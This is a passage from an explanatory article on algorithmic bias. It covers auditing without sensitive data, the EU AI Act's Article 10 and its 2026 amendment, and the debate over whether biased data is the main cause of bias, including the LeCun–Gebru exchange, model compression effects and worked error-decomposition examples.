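An auditor who doesn't know people's ethnicity can't calculate error rates by ethnicity. Many companies don't hold this information, partly because privacy law discourages them from collecting it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so auditors can calculate error rates by sex or age more easily than by ethnicity.

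Auditors sometimes guess a person's group from a name or postcode, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the guesses are right 80% of the time. The model's error rate will then be 12% for the people the auditor assigns to A and 18% for those assigned to B, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.

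Privacy rules exist for good reasons, since a list of employees by ethnicity or illness could itself be used to discriminate. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines how the EU's AI Act deals with the conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act legally requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or have it developed, to carry out several of the tests above. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers must have suitable practices for design choices, data collection and the origin of the data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*.

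Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. This applies especially to feedback loops, where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", according to the wording quoted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. An explanatory passage quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, applies these standards to labels too. A provider could otherwise satisfy the article with a well-balanced sample of prejudiced decisions.

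Article 10(5) of the Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on July 8, replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. One stated reason is that tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can also be biased. Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias.

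Using sensitive data must be "strictly necessary", a limit that EU privacy regulators had asked lawmakers to keep in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with strong security and measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
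- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Some of these conditions could make audits harder. If no other party may access the data, an independent auditor like those New York City requires might have to rely on the company's calculations. Deleting the data after a correction protects people's privacy, but a model that learns from its own decisions can become biased again. The company would then have to collect the data again.

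The permission has applied since the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, but the duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

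One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative".

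A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

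## Is the sample the most common source of algorithmic bias?

Writers on algorithmic bias often say that it comes mainly from data. IBM's *What is data bias?* makes the strongest claim, that algorithmic bias "is not caused by the algorithm itself" but by how developers collect and code training data. In 2020 Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that AI bias is generally the result of biased data. Critical Race Digital Studies' *When Bias Emerges* more cautiously calls training data "the most commonly cited source of algorithmic bias", and Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Problem with AI Discrimination* uses almost the same words. But the most commonly cited source may not cause the most bias.

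Supporters and critics of the claim often mean different things by "sample bias". Aaron Springer, in *Algorithmic Bias is Not Just Data Bias*, calls the claim a myth, because a model that learned from every parole decision ever made would probably still be unfair. This is a good argument against the narrow claim that unrepresentative samples are the main problem, but it doesn't affect the broad claim, which also counts a complete record of unfair decisions as a biased sample. *When Bias Emerges* uses the broad sense, which includes both faces missing from the data and judges' past decisions.

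The claim that biased data is the most common source of algorithmic bias is easier to defend than the same claim about sampling alone, partly because it covers more cases. Suresh and Guttag object to using "biased data" this broadly because the term then covers problems that need different fixes. They also point to harms that arise after data collection, such as fitting one model to groups that need different ones.

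### What incident databases can count

To test the claim, researchers would need a representative list of biased systems and the cause of the bias in each. The closest thing to such a list is the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI. Its most common tag for a known technical cause, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which means a model does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. "Distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data, is fourth with 39, also behind unsafe access and lack of transparency. Among causes tagged only as possible, "limited dataset" is the most common, with 26.

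These figures can't be used to rank the causes of bias, because they cover every kind of AI failure. It also isn't clear which tags count as sample bias. For example, a face recognition program that fails on a group missing from its training pictures has both a generalization failure and a limited dataset.

The tags also involve some guesswork. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so experts infer it from news reports and similar cases. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the tags were only "potential". Each incident had an average of 3.78 technical causes, and counting tags doesn't show which cause mattered most.

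Other collections don't show which source of bias is most common either. *AI for All* (2024) identifies incidents related to diversity and inclusion but leaves their causes to later research. The largest categories in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, include fraud and false information, which are kinds of harm, not causes of bias. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, trace 30 examples of bias through the stages of development, but they chose the examples to be varied, so the number from each stage doesn't measure how often bias arises there.

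Many cases also never reach a database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to people who can make themselves heard. A person unfairly rejected by a hiring model may not know a model was involved. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) adds that nobody knows how many AI systems are in use, so incident counts can't give the probability of a failure.

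The claim that data is the most common source of bias is based on how often people cite it, not on a measurement of what share of cases come from data.

### Reasons to suspect the data

Every learned model depends on data, but it also has a design and an objective. The simplest argument that the sample is the most common source of bias relies only on the dependence on data, so it doesn't show which of the three causes the most bias.

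A better argument is that the same fault appears in unrelated fields. Admissions decisions, arrests and medical spending were all used in place of something nobody had recorded, and each was less accurate for some groups. This is strong evidence that sample bias is common, but weaker evidence that it is more common than other causes, because researchers may find faulty data more often by looking for it first.

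Sample bias can also arise without anyone intending it. Amazon's recruiting tool penalised the word "women's" without anyone having to write a rule against it. Developers who train a model on past records with ordinary methods can reproduce the prejudice in those records without making any further mistake, which is a good reason to expect sample bias to be common.

But prejudice in the data can also make a model more favorable to the group that faced it. Like the borrowers whom a lender held to a higher standard, African Americans hired by prejudiced managers are likely to be unusually good. A model trained on their performance would hire more African American applicants than if the managers had been unbiased. *Bias In, Bias Out?* calls this "bias reversal".

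*Biased Programmers?* (2020) tested the claim in an experiment with about 400 AI engineers, who each built a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data and incentives. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. This is direct evidence for the claim, but it covers only one task, and the researchers chose how biased the data would be. With milder bias, differences between the engineers would have mattered more.

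### The exchange between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru

The best-known argument over the claim began in June 2020 with PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one. It searches artificial faces for one that would match the blurred photograph if shrunk. When a Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

Synced (2020) reports that Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its training pictures mostly showed white people, and that exactly the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

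Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, answered LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial she had recently given with a colleague, where, according to VentureBeat, she argued that fairness is also about society and about how people use technology to marginalise others. On this view, a face recognition program that was equally accurate for everyone could still be unfair if the police used it mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

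LeCun replied that he had never meant data was the only cause, and listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, its objective and how people use it. But he still considered data the primary source of bias in modern systems. Engineers used to design a model's features by hand, for instance by deciding which facial measurements it should use, and their choices could introduce bias. Modern networks learn their own features from raw pictures, and LeCun thought that choosing one type of network over another would not in itself bias a system against particular people. The most efficient remedy, he said, was to train the network on equal numbers of examples from each category.

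The Gradient collected other researchers' replies. Maxim Raginsky said that what a model learns depends on how the data, architecture, training method and loss function interact, and that LeCun's claim needed proof. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell worried that blaming the data lets designers avoid responsibility for their algorithms' hidden assumptions.

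El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with pictures of the whole American population, the loss function would affect how many faces came out white. He suggested that minimising squared error would make almost everyone look white, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black. In a simple case, the opposite happens. If 90 faces have a brightness of 80 and 10 have a brightness of 30, a model that must guess one value for a picture too blurred to judge minimises squared error by guessing the average, 75. It minimises absolute error by guessing the median, 80, which would be the same without the darker faces. His example may be backwards, but his general point holds, because the two loss functions give different answers from the same data.

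PULSE's developers, like LeCun, blamed unbalanced training data. When they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% depending on race, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture of Obama by starting the search from different random points. LeCun was probably right that the data mattered a great deal here, but the search method mattered too.

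LeCun and Gebru never settled the question. LeCun ended a thread of 17 tweets by asking for a rational discussion without emotion. Many researchers found this condescending to Gebru, an expert in the subject, while others thought he was arguing in good faith. Gebru declined to continue, and LeCun soon announced that he was leaving Twitter.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Catherine Stinson (2025) argues that such disputes confuse where a bias is located with who is responsible for it. For example, a developer may be negligent for using a biased dataset that somebody else collected. Stinson also describes a case where the data was accurate but the rule was unfair. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but had not hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

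The only way to fix that dataset would have been to change the pupils' names. The case shows that an algorithm can be biased even when its data is sound. But nobody had trained a model, so the case doesn't show how often this happens in machine learning.

### How design choices affect small groups

Sara Hooker, in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), argues that fixing data can't be enough, because real data is messy and developers can't foresee every feature that will cause bias. She says they should also consider how their design choices affect under-represented groups. One such choice is how long to train, since a model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. Another is whether to use differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding noise during training and limiting how much any one record can affect the model. This makes patterns that appear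 in only a few records the easiest to lose.

The commentary *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* agrees and adds that the choice of architecture and loss function can reduce or worsen unfairness.

Some of the evidence comes from compressing models, for instance so that they can run on a phone. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. The researchers then removed 95% of each network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the new errors affected some groups more than others. The right-hand column below applies the paper's relative changes to its original rates.

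| | Full model | With 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, younger people | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| All errors, older people | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| False positives, men | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| False positives, women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negatives, men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| False negatives, women | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that compression raised false positives by about 50% for men and only 6% for women. They conclude that compression preserves overall performance by losing accuracy on rare cases. The results by sex are more mixed than this suggests, because men still had fewer false positives than women, and the gap in false negatives narrowed slightly. The results by age are clearer, as the gap in errors between older and younger people grew from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points although the training data had not changed.

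A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data, which is the bias amplification that Wang and colleagues measured in school science marks. Zhao and colleagues found it in 2017 in software that labels what people in pictures are doing. To see how it can happen, suppose a collection has 300 pictures of people cooking, 200 of women and 100 of men. In half the pictures of each sex, the cook is facing away, and the model can't distinguish the men from the women. Labeling all of these cooks as women gives the fewest errors, so the model does that and mislabels half of the men. It then labels 250 of the 300 cooks as women, or 83%, when the true figure is 67%.

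Both the data and the design contribute to this result. If the pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, guessing "woman" would no longer be the better choice. With the original pictures, a model that guessed "woman" in two thirds of the unclear ones would get the overall proportion about right, but it would make about 67 errors instead of 50.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that both full and compressed networks amplified bias. It also notes that some measurements are unreliable. For example, lipstick can be hard to see in a photograph, so even a human judge may rely on whether the person looks like a woman.

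### Dividing a gap into bias, variance and noise

A developer who finds that a model makes more errors for one group needs to know whether more data would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts.

Noise ($N$) is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome. Bias ($B$), here only in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from that rule's, for instance because the model is too rigid. Variance ($V$) is the error that comes from the luck of which examples were in the sample. The gap between groups A and B is then

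$$\text{gap} = \big|(N_A-N_B)+(B_A-B_B)+(V_A-V_B)\big|$$

Suppose a model learned from 10,000 examples of group A and 100 of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Bias | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| Variance | 0.8% | 8.0% | 7.2 points |
| Total error | 8.8% | 20.0% | 11.2 points |

More examples from group B would reduce the difference in variance, which makes up 64% of the gap. A more flexible model could reduce the difference in bias. To reduce the difference in noise without making predictions worse for group A, the developer would have to record new features that are more informative about group B.

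A developer can't observe these parts directly, but a learning curve helps to separate them. The developer trains the model on random subsets of different sizes, tests each version on people it hasn't seen, and fits a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_g(n_g) = \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

This is the error formula from Rolf and colleagues without the term for other groups' data. The parameters $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ describe how error falls as the group's sample grows. In the example, group B's error curve, in percent, could be $80\,n^{-0.5} + 12$.

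| Examples from group B | Error in group B | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 11.2 points |
| 400 | 16.0% | 7.2 points |
| 1,600 | 14.0% | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 12.8% | 4.0 points |

The first 300 extra examples narrow the gap by 4 points, but the next 1,200 narrow it by only 2. Group B's error will not fall below 12%, however many examples the developer adds. This limit is hard to estimate from small samples, because most of the error at that size is error that more examples would remove.

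The curve doesn't show how much of the remaining 12% is bias and how much is noise. To find out, the developer can try other models on the same features. Noise is the same for all of them, so if a more flexible model has a lower limit, the difference was bias. If no model does better, the developer should look for better features. Direct estimates of noise are less helpful because they can vary widely with the method. For men in a dataset on adult incomes, Chen and colleagues estimated it at between 10% and 19% with one method and between 0.1% and 4% with another.

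In that dataset, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men who did. The gap between these false negative rates fell by 40% when the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues estimated that it would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. They estimated that the gap in false positive rates would be about 8 points, almost the same as the 7.8 points they measured on the full dataset, so more data of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

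Better features might reduce the gap in the model's error rates between men and women. Among managers and executives, the model failed to identify 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, and the gap was much smaller in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into narrower categories.

The smallest group doesn't always have the most errors. Chen and colleagues also used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%. In a third test, on book reviews, the researchers estimated that collecting more data on books by the less represented gender might remove the gap in error between genders.

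These results show that a shortage of data can explain much of one gap and almost none of another. However, the method measures error against the recorded labels, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in those labels, so the method can't compare the effect of prejudiced labels with that of model design.

### Changing the data and the model separately

*Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of facial expression recognition software, reports that unfair results often persist after developers address problems in the data. It presents this as a sign that the models themselves introduce bias, though it adds that biased data still matters. But the persistence doesn't by itself prove that the model is the cause, because the labels could still be wrong, or the new sample could be balanced by race but not by another relevant factor, such as lighting.

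A better test would change the data and the model separately and then together. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's face recognition experiment had roughly this design, varying both the mix of faces and the loss function, but it didn't estimate how much of the gap came from each. There seems to be no such estimate from 2025 or 2026. Even a perfect experiment might not produce a ranking of the sources of bias, as these invented gaps in error between two groups show.

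| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20 points | 5 points |
| Better data | 5 points | 4 points |

Changing only the data removes 15 points of the 20-point gap, and so does changing only the model. Each therefore seems to explain 75% of the gap, and the shares add up to 150%. This can happen when a gap depends on both causes, as in the compressed networks, where compression put some groups most at risk because they were rare in the data.

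A ranking would also depend on how researchers classify each case. The health algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need, which is measurement bias and therefore sample bias in the broad sense. But someone also chose cost as the target, and *When Bias Emerges* lists poorly chosen objectives separately from training data. Researchers who agree on the facts could therefore attribute the algorithm's bias to different causes.
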